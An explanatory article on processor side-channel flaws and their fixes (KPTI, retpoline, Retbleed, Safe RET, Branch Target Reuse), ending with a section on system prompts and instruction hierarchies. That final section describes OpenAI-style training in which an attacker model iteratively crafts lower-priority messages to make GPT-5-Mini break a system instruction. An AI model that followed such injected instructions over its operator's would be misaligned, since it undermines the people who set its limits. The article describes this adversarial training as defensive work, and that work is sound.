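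| Stop and start | The guest has the new kernel, but may leave the protection off because it still reads the old processor information |

Most of these failures are silent because programs still run normally, and an unprotected machine may even be faster than one with all the parts. One part can also need others in order to load. Vates (2026), which develops virtualisation software based on Xen, warned customers that AMD microcode for a different flaw needed both a newer version of Xen and firmware with the EntrySign repair.

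### When the hypervisor is the attacker

This division of labour does not work for virtual machines that SEV-SNP protects from their own host, because a malicious hypervisor would not run VERW. AMD's 2025 microcode therefore protected these guests from the hypervisor automatically. Microcode could do this because the hypervisor should never see a protected guest's data, so no one has to judge whether a particular switch matters.

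AMD also limited the information a hypervisor could give such a guest. Its firmware prevents the hypervisor from reporting an affected chip as immune to either variant. The hypervisor may report that VERW clears the data, but AMD told customers to confirm this by checking the microcode revision in the processor's signed report.

The automatic protection still missed a case. *SKYFALL*, an attack published in November 2026, relies on the finding that AMD's processors also compute microtags from the physical addresses they use to handle data that ordinary software can't reach. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers, from ETH Zurich and Google, made the hypervisor start a protected virtual machine in a way that was bound to fail. Before the start failed, the processor brought part of the machine's saved state into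 the cache, and the failed start skipped the usual cleanup. The hypervisor then read the data left there through TSA.

The team recovered saved register values and a disk-encryption key. To get the key, they altered the virtual machine to pause while the key was in its registers, which a real attacker could not do. They say an attacker could instead use an existing technique to step through the machine's execution until the key appeared. They also used the flaw to read AMD's microcode patches in decrypted form.

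AMD's correction for Skyfall is more microcode, dated 12 August 2026. AMD planned to deliver it to server makers as firmware in November.

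## Kernel page-table isolation: the operating system's answer to Meltdown

Kernel page-table isolation (KPTI), the main defence against Meltdown, needs no new microcode, unlike VERW and the controls against Spectre v2. The flaw remains in the processor, but the operating system removes nearly all kernel memory from the address map used while a program runs, so the attack has almost nothing to read.

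### Why the fix went into the kernel

Meltdown relies on a permission check that comes too late during an ordinary memory read. A late check alone does not cause a leak. *Kernel Isolation* (Gruss, Hansen and Gregg, 2018) explains that AMD's processors also check late but don't continue with data that the program isn't allowed to read.

In slides for analysts dated 3 January 2018, *Side Channel Analysis Security issue*, Intel listed operating-system and firmware updates for Spectre v2 but only operating-system updates for Meltdown. In a white paper the same month, Intel (2018) described new microcode for Spectre v2. For Meltdown, it described a second set of page tables and promised hardware support in future processors. Intel adds in its security advisory on Meltdown that the attack runs entirely in the attacker's own code, so kernel developers have no faulty code to correct and must move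 the data out of reach. Intel did not say in any of these documents whether microcode could have fixed the flaw.

Others said or suspected that a microcode update couldn't fix Meltdown. On 2 January, The Register's *'Kernel memory leaking' Intel processor design flaw forces Linux, Windows redesign* (2018) reported that an update apparently could not address the problem. Lipp and colleagues had found no documentation on whether one could. In *Kroah-Hartman*, a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, jcm (2018) gave a more detailed argument that simple instructions never reach the microcode sequencer, the patch memory is tiny, and microcode controls only some aspects of the circuits that translate addresses. An update could perhaps turn off speculation or the cache, but either change would make the processor extremely slow.

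This argument fits the known limits of match registers, but it is still an outsider's inference. Only Intel knows which control bits its designers built into the circuits for memory reads, and whether one of them could have stopped the leak without slowing the processor too much.

The hardware fix that Lipp and colleagues preferred was a fixed split between kernel and user addresses. It would also have needed a control bit, which they proposed adding to a register such as CR4. New kernels would set the bit, and old kernels would run as before without setting it. The researchers expected very little loss of speed, but the fix was not available on chips already on sale, which had no such bit.

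### KAISER: a defence against a different attack

Kernel developers could act quickly because researchers at Graz University of Technology had already published the method for another purpose. Operating systems load the kernel at a random address each time the computer starts, so an attacker who finds a kernel bug doesn't know where to find the code and data needed to exploit it. This precaution is called kernel address space layout randomisation (KASLR).

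By 2017, several attacks could find the kernel anyway. A program that tries to read a kernel address gets an error, but how long the error takes depends on whether anything is mapped at that address. If something is mapped there, the processor keeps the translation, and a second attempt fails slightly sooner.

In *KASLR is Dead*, Gruss, Lipp and colleagues proposed KAISER, a system that stops this by removing the kernel from the program's page tables. On a Core i7-6700K with an ordinary kernel, the second error took 12,282 clock cycles for a mapped address and 12,307 for an unmapped one. With KAISER, it took 14,621 cycles in both cases, so the attacker could not tell whether an address was mapped. KAISER also stopped two related attacks, one of which used TSX to avoid the slow error handling.

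Gruss (2017), in *[RFC, PATCH] x86_64*, offered the code to Linux developers on 4 May 2017. In June, Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero reported Meltdown to Intel. Lipp and colleagues write that the activity around the KAISER patch after this report led them to investigate the flaw themselves. Four of the six KAISER researchers co-wrote *Meltdown*, which confirms that KAISER stopped the attack from leaking kernel memory.

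KAISER was a proof of concept and was not designed to be reliable enough for general use. Linux developers spent months finding tests that crashed it and fixing the causes. They renamed it KPTI shortly before adding it to the main kernel. Microsoft and Apple wrote their own versions, called KVA Shadow and Double Map.

### One system call under KPTI

A program makes a system call when it asks the kernel to do something, such as read a file. The processor finds the current page tables through a register called CR3, which holds the address of the top-level table. Before KPTI, CR3 kept the same value throughout the call, because one set of tables covered both the program and the kernel.

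Linux now keeps two sets of page tables for each program, as described in its documentation, *Page Table Isolation (PTI)*. The kernel's set maps everything. The user set maps the program's own memory and a small entry area with the code and data needed to enter and leave the kernel.

The two top-level tables are next to each other in memory, 4,096 bytes apart. Since 4,096 is 2¹², their addresses differ only in bit 12. Suppose the kernel's table is at 0x1a2000 and the user table is at 0x1a3000. A system call then works as follows:

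1. The program runs with 0x1a3000 in CR3 and executes the system-call instruction.
2. The processor enters privileged mode and jumps to the entry code. CR3 hasn't changed yet, so this code can use only what the user tables map.
3. The entry code clears bit 12, which changes CR3 to 0x1a2000. The whole kernel is now available.
4. The kernel reads the file and copies the contents into the program's memory, which its own tables also map.
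5. The exit code sets bit 12 again and returns to the program.

Gruss and colleagues chose the fixed spacing because the entry code has very few registers to work with and may lack information about whether it has interrupted a program or the kernel. The spacing lets the code switch page tables by changing one bit, without searching for the right table.

A kernel bug that skipped the page-table switch in step 5 would leave the program running with all of the kernel mapped. To prevent this, Linux marks the program's memory as non-executable in the kernel's page tables. If the kernel returns to the program without switching tables, the program crashes on its first instruction, so developers notice the mistake immediately.

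Non-maskable interrupts, which also complicate late microcode loading, can arrive between the two parts of step 5, when the kernel has switched tables but has not yet left privileged mode. Their handler needs a separate way to work out which tables to restore.

### Keeping cached translations

Changing CR3 traditionally empties the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), the processor's store of recent address translations, because the old translations may be wrong under the new tables. Under KPTI, each system call would therefore empty the TLB twice, and the processor would have to look up the same translations repeatedly.

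Many processors avoid this with a feature called process-context identifiers (PCID). The processor tags each translation with a number for the set of tables it came from. After a switch, it ignores translations with a different tag but doesn't delete them, so they are still there when it switches back. Linux has supported PCID since version 4.14. PCID gives the kernel more work when it changes a mapping, because it may have to remove old translations under both tags.

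Linux also had to stop marking kernel pages as "global", a setting that made the processor keep their translations when CR3 changed. A program could have used those translations even though its own tables no longer contained the kernel, which would have defeated the protection. Linux developers put the resulting slowdown at no more than 1%.

Windows uses the same mark differently, applying it to the program's pages in the user tables so that their translations survive the switch into the kernel. ARM processors have separate table registers for user and kernel addresses, which lets Apple avoid a second set of tables on its ARM-based devices. Each time Apple's kernel returns to a program, it shrinks the range that the kernel register covers.

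### What programs can still read

The processor needs some kernel memory as it enters the kernel, before any code can change CR3. The user tables therefore map the entry and exit code, the table of interrupt handler addresses, and a few structures for each core. Meltdown can still read all of these.

KAISER left more kernel memory exposed because it also mapped every thread's kernel stack, which holds the kernel's working data during a call and could contain secrets. In the user page tables, Linux developers replaced these stacks with small entry stacks, which the kernel uses only briefly and which hold much less data.

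Lipp and colleagues thought that the remaining areas held no passwords or similar secrets but might contain pointers, which are addresses within the kernel. One leaked pointer can be enough to calculate where the kernel is and defeat KASLR. They suggested sending every such pointer through a small piece of code at an unrelated random address, and left the effect on performance for later work. Microsoft decided not to protect KASLR in general with KVA Shadow, to keep the design simple. This seems reasonable, because an attacker who learns a kernel address still needs a second flaw to use it.

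KPTI also protects only against attacks in which the processor ignores the permission bit for kernel pages. By late 2018, researchers had found related flaws in which processors ignored other page-table bits, and Gruss, Hansen and Gregg wrote that these needed additional defences.

### What KPTI costs

Early estimates of the slowdown varied widely. Gruss and colleagues measured an average of 0.28% for KAISER and a maximum of 0.68%. The Register expected losses of 5% to 30% and reported a test in which the database PostgreSQL ran 17% to 23% slower.

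Much of the difference comes from the programs tested. Most of the KAISER tests came from PARSEC and SPLASH-2x, two collections of programs that mainly calculate and seldom call the kernel. The PostgreSQL test repeated the query `SELECT 1`, which just returns the number 1. This gives the database almost nothing to compute, so the kernel spends an unusually large share of the time passing messages back and forth.

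Brendan Gregg, a performance engineer at Netflix, tested the relationship directly. For *KPTI/KAISER Meltdown Initial Performance Regressions* (2018), he wrote a program that made system calls at an adjustable rate and read a chosen amount of memory between calls. He ran it with and without KPTI and checked the results against other software.

| Source | Workload | System calls per second per CPU | Slowdown |
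|---|---|---|---|
| Gregg | Test program, 100 MB of memory, no PCID | 5,000 | 2.1% |
| Gregg | The same, with PCID | 5,000 | 0.5% |
| Gruss, Hansen and Gregg | Test program, no PCID | 50,000 | 2.6% |
| Gruss, Hansen and Gregg | The same, with PCID | 50,000 | 1.1% |
| Gregg | MySQL database, 8 CPUs | 75,000 | 5% |
| Gregg | MySQL database, 64 CPUs | 75,000 | 3% |
| Gregg | Application under a stress test | 210,000 | 25% |

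At the highest system call rates, Gregg's test program ran more than 800% slower without PCID. The processor spent about half of its cycles searching page tables, and the number of instructions it completed per cycle fell from 0.86 to 0.10. Real applications are unlikely to come close to these call rates. At Netflix, database services made the most system calls, around 50,000 per second per CPU, and many other services made fewer than 10,000. Gregg expected Netflix's cloud systems to lose between 0.1% and 6% of their performance, and less than 2% after tuning.

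Part of that tuning was to use huge pages, which cover much more memory than the usual 4 kilobytes, so a program needs fewer translations. With KPTI and huge pages, the test program at 5,000 calls per second ran 3.0% faster than it had before KPTI. Huge pages would presumably have sped up the unprotected kernel too, so KPTI may still have slowed the program down.

Monitoring data from customers' machines also suggests that the typical overhead was small. Datadog's *The Meltdown/Spectre Saga* reports that the kernel's average share of processor time rose noticeably after 3 January 2018, but by less than 1% of total processor use. It returned to normal nine days later, presumably because of further updates. An average like this can hide large slowdowns on a few busy database servers.

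Kernel page-table isolation uses little extra memory, 4 kilobytes for each process and nearly 2 megabytes for the whole system. On Windows, some drivers and antivirus programs relied on programs and the kernel sharing one address space, which caused compatibility problems until later updates fixed them.

### Estimating the cost for one machine

An administrator can make a rough estimate with a simple formula:

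overhead = system calls per second × added cycles per call ÷ clock rate.

According to the Linux documentation, each write to CR3 takes on the order of a hundred cycles. A system call needs two, so KPTI adds about 200 cycles. For a processor that runs at 3 GHz, or 3 billion cycles per second, and handles 50,000 calls per second, the estimate is

50,000 × 200 ÷ 3,000,000,000 = 0.0033, or about 0.33%.

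Gruss, Hansen and Gregg measured an overhead of 1.1% at this call rate with PCID and 2.6% without it. If their processor also ran at 3 GHz, these figures correspond to about 660 and 1,560 added cycles per call. The CR3 writes would then account for less than a third of the overhead even with PCID. Much of the rest comes after the switch, when the processor has to look up translations again or reload data that the additional page tables have pushed out of its caches.

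The number of added cycles therefore depends on the program. In Gregg's stress test, the application also switched between threads 27,000 times per second, and Gregg counts each switch as a system call. With 200 cycles per event, the formula gives a loss of 1.6% for the combined 237,000 events per second, but Gregg measured 25%, or roughly 3,200 cycles per event at 3 GHz. He traced the loss to page-table searches. His curve, which included such searches, had predicted less than 12%. The formula is useful for identifying machines where the loss will be small, but anyone with a high call rate should measure the real workload.

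### Chips that don't need KPTI

In March 2018 Intel announced that it had redesigned parts of its processors to block Meltdown and Spectre v2. Its chief executive, Brian Krzanich, described the change as "protective walls" between applications and privilege levels, according to Laptop Mag's *Intel Vows Meltdown, Spectre Hardware Fixes This Year*. Spectre v1 would still need software fixes. Fortune (2018) reported that the first redesigned chips, Cascade Lake server processors and some 8th-generation Core processors, were due later that year and would avoid much of the slowdown from the software patches.

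A kernel needs to recognise these chips to avoid slowing them down needlessly. Intel calls Meltdown "rogue data cache load", and *Processors Affected by Speculative Execution Side Channel Issues* describes a bit named RDCL_NO, which is bit 0 of the read-only register 0x10A. The kernel first uses `cpuid` to check whether the register exists. If it exists and bit 0 is 1, the processor is not susceptible, and Linux leaves KPTI off, as it does on AMD's processors. On an older Intel chip without the register, Linux generally assumes that the flaw is present and turns KPTI on.

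### Turning the protection off

Administrators can override this choice with a Linux start-up option. `pti=on` forces KPTI on, and `pti=off` or the older `nopti` turns it off. On 18 December 2017, before Meltdown was public, developers described `nopti` in a patch posted to the Linux kernel mailing list (LKML, 2017) and warned that it removes hardening. Gregg used `nopti` to measure his test program without KPTI.

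Since 2019, Linux has also had a broader option, `mitigations=off`, which disables KPTI together with the kernel's other optional defences against processor flaws, including the buffer clearing with VERW. It is convenient for someone who wants the most speed, but it removes protections that barely affect performance as well as those that slow the system noticeably. An administrator whose only problem is slow system calls gives up less protection with `pti=off`.

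As with the Downfall fix, turning off KPTI may be reasonable on an isolated computer that runs only its owner's calculations, although such a computer probably makes few system calls and would gain little speed. A busy database server would gain more, but if it shares a kernel with other customers' programs, any of them could then read its data. An administrator has to restart Linux to turn KPTI on or off.

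## Retpoline and other fixes made by compilers

Kernel page-table isolation does not protect against Spectre, in which the victim's own code reads the secret, but developers can change that code. For Spectre v2, they replace the indirect branches that an attacker can mislead. For Spectre v1, they stop a read from doing harm when it runs ahead of its safety check. A large program can need changes in thousands of places, so compilers make many of them.

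### A jump with a harmless wrong guess

The x86 instruction set has no way to make an indirect branch while preventing the processor from predicting its target. Paul Turner, an engineer at Google, worked around this by supplying a harmless prediction that the processor would always use instead of an attacker's. He called the technique retpoline, from "return" and "trampoline".

Retpoline relies on the way processors handle function calls. The `call` instruction saves the return address, which is the address of the instruction after it, on the stack, an area of ordinary memory that the program can change. The processor also keeps a private copy in the return stack buffer, a small table that programs can't read. When the function ends, the `ret` instruction returns to the address on the stack. Reading the stack may take time, so the processor meanwhile speculates from the address in the buffer.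 Normally the two addresses are the same.

Retpoline makes them differ on purpose. Suppose a program has to jump to the address in register `r11`, which is 0x5000. An ordinary compiler would produce the single instruction `jmp r11`. A compiler that supports retpoline produces this sequence, which starts here at address 0x1000:

```
0x1000               call  set_target
0x1005  trap:        pause
0x1007               jmp   trap
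0x1009  set_target:  mov   [rsp], r11
0x100d               ret
```

1. The `call` jumps to 0x1009. The instruction itself contains this destination, so the processor doesn't need the indirect branch predictor. It saves 0x1005 as the return address, both on the stack and in the return stack buffer.
2. The `mov` writes 0x5000 over the return address on the stack. (The register `rsp` holds the location of the top of the stack.) The buffer still contains 0x1005.
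3. The `ret` starts a return. The processor takes its prediction from the buffer and speculatively continues at 0x1005.
4. At 0x1005 it enters a loop that pauses and jumps back to the start. The loop reads no data, so it leaves nothing in the cache for an attacker to measure.
5. The processor finishes reading the stack, finds 0x5000 there, and discards the speculative work. The program continues at 0x5000, as it would have done after `jmp r11`.

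| Moment | Return address on the stack | Return address in the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| After `call` | 0x1005 | 0x1005 |
| After `mov` | 0x5000 | 0x1005 |
| During `ret` | 0x5000, the real destination | 0x1005, the speculative one |

The processor executes the `pause` and the `jmp` only speculatively. Turner included `pause` only so that the loop would use fewer of the core's resources, and Intel adds an LFENCE after it. LFENCE is normally slow, but it adds little delay here because the processor always abandons the loop.

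Calling a function through a pointer requires one more `call` around the whole sequence, to give the function an address to return to. Both copies of that address are correct, so the processor predicts the function's return as usual.

A retpoline mispredicts every time, so it is slower than a branch the processor predicts well. Turner found that it took almost exactly as long as an ordinary indirect branch with prediction switched off. Fogh (2018), in *In debt to Retpoline*, timed a deliberately unfavourable test on a Core i7-6700K. The test averaged about 350 clock cycles with an ordinary indirect jump and between 402 and 411 with five versions of retpoline. In another test, where later instructions had to wait for earlier ones anyway, retpoline added no time. Compilers can avoid some of the slowdown by adding a check for the most likely destination. If it matches, the program takes a direct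 jump, which needs no retpoline.

### Rebuilding the program, and undoing it at start-up

Retpoline protects only the branches it replaces, so developers have to rebuild all the code in a program or kernel with a compiler that supports it. Programmers can't easily list these branches, because compilers insert some that don't appear in the source code, and calls into shared libraries add many more. Hand-written assembly code doesn't pass through the compiler's code generator, so programmers must add retpolines to it themselves. Browsers and other programs that generate machine code while running can include retpolines in that code.

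Turner did not think most programs needed this. An attacker must know the victim's code and memory layout in detail and have some way to observe the effect. Operating-system kernels are the easiest targets on both counts, since copies of the same Linux or Windows version are much alike, and every program shares a cache and some memory with the kernel.

Linux keeps central copies of the retpoline code, one for each register that might hold a destination, because a complete retpoline at every indirect branch would make the kernel noticeably larger. The compiler replaces each indirect branch with a direct jump or call to the right copy. Keeping the code in a few places also makes retpoline easy to remove. When Linux starts, it checks whether the processor needs retpoline. If not (because it has enhanced IBRS, for example), Linux overwrites the copies with ordinary indirect branches. A distributor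 can therefore publish one kernel for old and new machines. Most applications have no such mechanism and would keep their retpolines on every chip.

Leaving retpolines in place on newer Intel processors can cause false alarms as well as waste time. These chips have Control-flow Enforcement Technology, which detects attacks that overwrite return addresses, and retpoline overwrites a return address too. Intel therefore gave every chip with this technology enhanced IBRS as well, so that a kernel can remove its retpolines.

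### What retpoline needs from the processor

Retpoline works only if `ret` takes its prediction from the return stack buffer. The instruction set does not guarantee this, because it defines only where a return finally goes. Intel therefore calls retpoline a hybrid of software and hardware measures, and says that some processor models need updated microcode to make their speculation predictable enough. On Broadwell and earlier Intel chips, returns behave as retpoline requires once the latest microcode is loaded.

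Skylake and closely related processors behave differently when the return stack buffer is empty. A return may then use the indirect branch predictor, which retpoline is designed to avoid.

The buffer can run out of entries in several ways. Intel tells programmers to count on only 16, so after a chain of 20 nested function calls, the buffer may be empty for the last few returns. A deep sleep state can also empty it, as can an IBPB, the command that protects programs from each other's branch training. Even the register write that loads a microcode update may empty it, so one patch layer could briefly weaken another.

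Kernels deal with most of these cases by refilling the buffer. Turner's routine makes 16 calls in a row, and each leaves the address of a harmless loop in the buffer. The calls also put 16 unneeded 8-byte return addresses on the stack, so the routine moves the stack pointer back by 128 bytes to discard them before the program continues.

Refilling at fixed moments does not help with long chains of calls, because their depth depends on what the program is doing. Intel judged the risk of an attack through these chains to be low, since the attacker would need far more control over the victim than Spectre v2 usually requires.

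Cloud operators move running virtual machines between servers, and often make every server look like the oldest model in the group. A guest kernel might then identify its processor as a Broadwell, skip the refilling, and later run on a Skylake. Intel defined a bit, RSBA, that the hypervisor can set to indicate to the guest that this may happen.

Fogh, who had also worked on the original Spectre paper, objected to putting retpoline in general-purpose compilers. In February 2018 he called it "fundamentally broken" because it would create a long-term burden. Old programs stay in use for years, often without support, and any future processor that predicted returns differently could make them unsafe. Chip designers would have to preserve an internal detail they had never promised to keep. He preferred either a faster but less secure fix, such as an LFENCE before each indirect branch, or a slower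 one that relied on documented behaviour.

Much of this has held up. Fogh foresaw a conflict with hardware that checks where a program jumps, and Intel now warns that retpoline may not be fully effective on two of its later low-power designs, Goldmont Plus and Tremont. But according to Trujillo and Yan's *TONTOU*, the LFENCE option that AMD first recommended for its own processors proved insufficient, and AMD switched to ordinary retpoline. The debt is much smaller for a kernel that can replace its retpolines at start-up than for an abandoned application.

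### Retbleed: when returns are the weak point

Retbleed, Wikner and Razavi's 2022 attack, showed that an attacker could make a processor mispredict returns as well. On Intel's Skylake-era chips, it used long call chains to empty the return stack buffer, a case Intel had thought unlikely to matter. On AMD's chips, the buffer did not have to be empty, because an attacker could make the general branch predictor supply the destination of a return. Linux kernel documentation accordingly lists buffer underflow as a problem only on Intel processors.

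Retpoline had replaced the kernel's indirect branches with returns, which were also vulnerable on these chips. The ordinary returns at the end of every kernel function were vulnerable too, and retpoline had never covered those.

Wikner and Razavi measured the overhead of the repairs at 14% on AMD chips and 39% on Intel chips, where the fix was a return to IBRS. Linux developers later added call-depth tracking, an option for Intel chips with less overhead, in which the kernel counts its own calls and refills the buffer when it would otherwise run out.

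The AMD fix, jmp2ret, again needed a compiler. It replaces every return in the kernel with a direct jump to one shared return instruction. Each time a program enters the kernel, the kernel clears anything the predictor has stored about that instruction. Doing the same for thousands of separate returns would have taken far too long.

### Spectre v1: find the dangerous code or slow all of it

A compiler can replace every instance of the kind of instruction that Spectre v2 exploits, because it is recognisable. Spectre v1 exploits ordinary conditional branches, which appear throughout programs and are mostly harmless. In the example of the 16-item list, the processor might predict that the check on *x* will pass, and so read item 1,000.

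One remedy is to put a strict LFENCE between the check and the read. This makes the processor wait every time, even though its guess would almost always have been right.

Index masking is usually cheaper. The program lets the processor guess but calculates the item number so that a wrong guess can't reach outside the list:

safe index = *x* AND mask,

where the mask is all ones if *x* is less than 16 and all zeros otherwise. The program has to produce the mask without a branch, since the processor could mispredict that as well. On x86 it compares *x* with 16, which sets a flag if *x* is smaller, and a second instruction spreads the flag across a whole register. For *x* = 5 the mask is all ones and the safe index is still 5. For *x* = 1,000 the mask is zero, so even if the processor runs ahead of the check, it reads item 0, which the caller was allowed to see anyway.

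Both remedies work only where someone applies them. Linux developers mark vulnerable reads by hand, using tools that search for suspicious code. Microsoft tried to automate the search in its C and C++ compiler, which inserts an LFENCE where it detects a dangerous pattern. Paul Kocher, one of Spectre's discoverers, tested the compiler in early 2018 on 15 short vulnerable functions and found it left most of them unprotected.

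Such searches tend to miss vulnerable code because the bounds check is only the best-known example. A program might also test whether a value is a number or an address before using it. If the processor guesses the result wrongly, it can treat a number chosen by the attacker as an address and read from there, even though the code contains no bounds check.

**Speculative load hardening**, a feature of the LLVM compiler, avoids the search by treating every conditional branch as potentially vulnerable. The compiled program keeps a value that stays all zeros as long as the processor is on the correct path. After each branch, a conditional move (an instruction that copies a value only if a condition holds, and that the processor doesn't predict) sets the value to all ones if the processor has taken a wrong path. The program then ORs this value with addresses or loaded data, which leaves them unchanged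 on the correct path but turns them into all ones on a wrong path, so an attacker learns nothing from them.

The extra instructions slow programs down. LLVM's documentation reports that a large server program handled 29% fewer queries per second with load hardening and 62% fewer with LFENCE after its branches. Few companies would accept either slowdown across a whole data centre. These protections are more plausible for a small cryptographic library that holds valuable keys. Kernel developers have generally preferred to keep looking for individual vulnerable reads.

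*SpecIBT* (2026), a paper on formally verified defences, points out that attackers can still sometimes read kernel memory on Linux, even though many developers have spent years working on Spectre. It attributes this to coding mistakes, poor compromises between speed and security, and overly optimistic assumptions about the hardware. Projects with fewer people, which rely on whatever their compiler and operating system provide, are probably worse off.

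### Safe RET and the badly timed interrupt

The fix for Retbleed on AMD processors was bypassed after about a year. In 2023 researchers described Inception, which the Linux kernel's *Speculative Return Stack Overflow (SRSO)* page attributes to a fault in how AMD's processors recognise calls. A processor may mistakenly predict that another instruction is a `call` and add an entry to its return predictor. An attacker could use this to plant a false return address after the kernel's cleanup.

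Linux developers replaced jmp2ret with Safe RET. It still sends every kernel return to one shared place, but now does the cleaning immediately before the return:

1. The function jumps to the shared sequence instead of executing its own `ret`.
2. The sequence makes a `call`, which puts a harmless address at the top of the return stack buffer.
3. It moves the stack pointer past the address that the `call` also left on the stack.
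4. It executes `ret`. The processor speculates at the harmless address, then corrects itself and goes back to the function's real caller.

Like retpoline, Safe RET makes the processor mispredict to a place the kernel has chosen. It relies on nothing changing the buffer between steps 2 and 4, which are only a few instructions apart.

Trujillo and Yan found that an interrupt can arrive in that gap. An ordinary program can set timers, and when one expires, the processor leaves its kernel work to run an interrupt handler, whose own calls and returns alter the buffer. Combined with Inception, this let the researchers plant a false address after step 2. On a Zen 2 machine with the latest defences, they read kernel memory at an average of 5.47 bytes per second with about 92% accuracy, which is slow but enough for something as short as a password hash. They located the file that contains the administrator's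 password hash in 5 of 10 attempts, which took 18 minutes on average.

AMD's *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026), a notice dated 6 August, lists processors from Zen 1 to Zen 4 and says that the issue "appears to be associated with the Linux implementation" of Safe RET. The gap is in Linux's code and a kernel patch can close it, but Linux needs Safe RET only because AMD's processors act on calls that don't exist. The researchers also caused mispredictions in the kernel on Intel chips, though they did not build a complete attack there. Intel paid them a bounty but did not think a fix was required.

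The Linux kernel's *ChangeLog 7.1.7* (2026) describes the solution that Borislav Petkov of AMD and David Kaplan chose. If an interrupt has landed inside the sequence, the kernel sets the registers to the values they would have had at the end of it and never executes the interrupted `ret`. This adds work only after such an interrupt. Linux could instead have blocked interrupts during the sequence, but it would have had to do so at every return in the kernel, and software can't block every kind of interrupt. Issuing an IBPB at each entry to the kernel would have made Linux much slower.

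Even this small change went wrong once. Linux maintainers released it on 6 August for several versions, including the older 6.1 series (Linux kernel, *ChangeLog 6.1.181*, 2026). The next morning they withdrew the 6.1 version as "incorrect" and issued another (Linux kernel, *ChangeLog 6.1.182*, 2026). BellSoft's *CVE-2026-68480* (2026) gives 6.1.182 as the first fixed version for one of the company's Linux releases. Administrators who had installed the 6.1 update on the first evening had to update and restart again.

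Retpoline has a similar gap between its `call` and its `ret`. Trujillo and Yan think an interrupt in that gap could in theory cause a misprediction, but that attackers would find this hard to exploit because they can't control what the interrupt handler leaves in the buffer.

### Branch Target Reuse: code that changes after the fix

A compiler normally does its work before the program runs. A just-in-time (JIT) compiler keeps working during the run, and often replaces old code with new code in the same memory. VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (September 2026) shows that this can defeat the usual protections. The processor correctly executes the new instructions, but its branch predictor may still hold an entry point from the old ones. The processor can then speculatively jump into the middle of the new code, skipping any checks the compiler put at the beginning.

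GraalVM, Oracle's system for running programs in several languages, shows the difficulty. In the strictest mode of its sandbox for untrusted code, the compiler masks every memory access so that the code can't reach outside its own area, much as index masking confines *x* to the list. The VUSec researchers could get the compiler to produce code in which a speculative jump to an old entry point would skip the mask and go directly to the read. In their tests, GraalVM's background activity cleared the stale predictions before the researchers could use them, but they did not expect this to be a reliable defence.

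They did complete an attack on the Linux kernel. The kernel compiles small filter programs supplied by ordinary users, for instance to restrict which system calls a program may make. On recent Intel processors with all default protections on, they read 8 bytes per second. OpenNET's *BTR* (2026), a Russian news report, says this was fast enough to extract the administrator's password hash in three to five minutes.

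The processor makers told VUSec that suitable mechanisms such as IBPB already existed and that the fix belonged in software. Linux developers had added a software fix in July, before the disclosure. OSV's *CVE-2026-64508* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, explains that the kernel now clears the indirect branch predictors before it reuses memory that held an earlier filter. It skips this step for unusually large programs, because those ordinary users can load are always well below the size limit. Developers also added a warning in case that assumption fails.

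OSV's *CVE-2026-64507* (2026) records one exception. Linux skips the clearing if it already reaches these filters through a retpoline, presumably because a retpoline never uses the stale prediction. On this path, then, the 2018 compiler fix blocks an attack that gets past enhanced IBRS, the hardware feature that replaced retpolines on newer chips.

The kernel's fix does not protect other JIT compilers, whose developers have to find their own. Oracle now has GraalVM place compiled code at random locations, so that an attacker can't easily get new code placed where old code used to be. In Firefox, the VUSec researchers showed that stale predictions survive long enough on Intel chips to be useful to an attacker, but they did not build a full attack. Mozilla prefers to defend against such attacks by running each website in a separate process, which would leave little worth stealing in the attacker's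 address space, but Firefox does not yet do this everywhere.

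## System prompts: changing a model's behaviour with text

A compiler can protect a program from a processor flaw by changing the program's instructions, without changing the processor. Developers can similarly change an AI model's behaviour by adding a system prompt to the text the model receives. The model's weights stay the same, but every response also depends on the added text.

### How text changes the output

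A chatbot's server joins the system prompt, the user's message and any earlier messages into one text, with markers showing where each message begins and whether it came from the operator or the user. The server splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In each layer, the model updates each token's numbers using those of the tokens before it. The system prompt comes first, so it can influence everything that follows. The same weights process the system prompt and the user's text, and no separate part of the model enforces the system prompt.

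After the last layer, the model calculates a score for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score *zᵢ*, its probability is

*pᵢ* = e^*zᵢ* ÷ (the sum of e^*zⱼ* over all tokens *j*).

Suppose someone asks a shop's chatbot for medical advice, and the only plausible first words are "Sure", with a score of 2, and "Sorry", with a score of 0. The probability of "Sure" is e² ÷ (e² + e⁰), or 88%. The shop then adds a system prompt that limits the chatbot to questions about its products, and the scores change to 0.5 for "Sure" and 3 for "Sorry". The probability of "Sure" falls to about 8%. The prompt has made the unwanted answer less likely without changing the model's weights, but that answer is still possible.

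The operator has to supply the prompt again in each conversation, much as a computer has to reload a microcode update after each reset. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company's Claude apps do this at the start of every conversation. The prompt gives Claude recent information, such as details of Anthropic's current products, and encourages it to discuss topics factually. Anthropic can revise this text at any time without retraining the model.

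### Training a model to rank instructions

A system prompt is of little use if the user can cancel it by asking. In 2024 Wallace and other OpenAI researchers proposed training models to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, a fixed order of priority for conflicting instructions. OpenAI now uses four levels, from highest to lowest priority: its own system message, the application developer's message, the user's message, and text returned by tools such as a search engine.

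Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule mathematically. Let *B₀* be the set of all possible responses and *Cᵢ* the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at level *i*. Starting from the highest level,

*Bᵢ* = *Bᵢ₋₁* ∩ *Cᵢ* if at least one response is in both sets, and *Bᵢ* = *Bᵢ₋₁* if none is.

In one example, the system message bans the word "pixel" and the user asks for a definition of it. The model should define a "picture element" without using the banned word, which satisfies both instructions. If the system message instead forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response satisfies both, and the model should ignore the user's request.

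The model doesn't run this rule as a program. It has to learn to behave as the rule requires, and Guo and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to do so as follows:

1. The researchers prepare a high-priority instruction, such as a banned word, and a short Python program that checks whether a response obeys it.
2. An attacker model generates a lower-priority message intended to make GPT-5-Mini break the instruction. It tests the message, sees the result and revises it, up to a fixed number of tries.
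3. GPT-5-Mini generates several responses to the final message, and the Python program marks each one as a pass or a fail.
4. The training software adjusts GPT-5-Mini's weights to make passing responses more likely.

Using a Python program as the judge limits the training to simple rules. The alternative is to use another AI model as the judge, but *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that when the system prompt and the user disagreed, such judges tended to wrongly prefer responses that obeyed the user. On one group of examples with frequent conflicts, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing.

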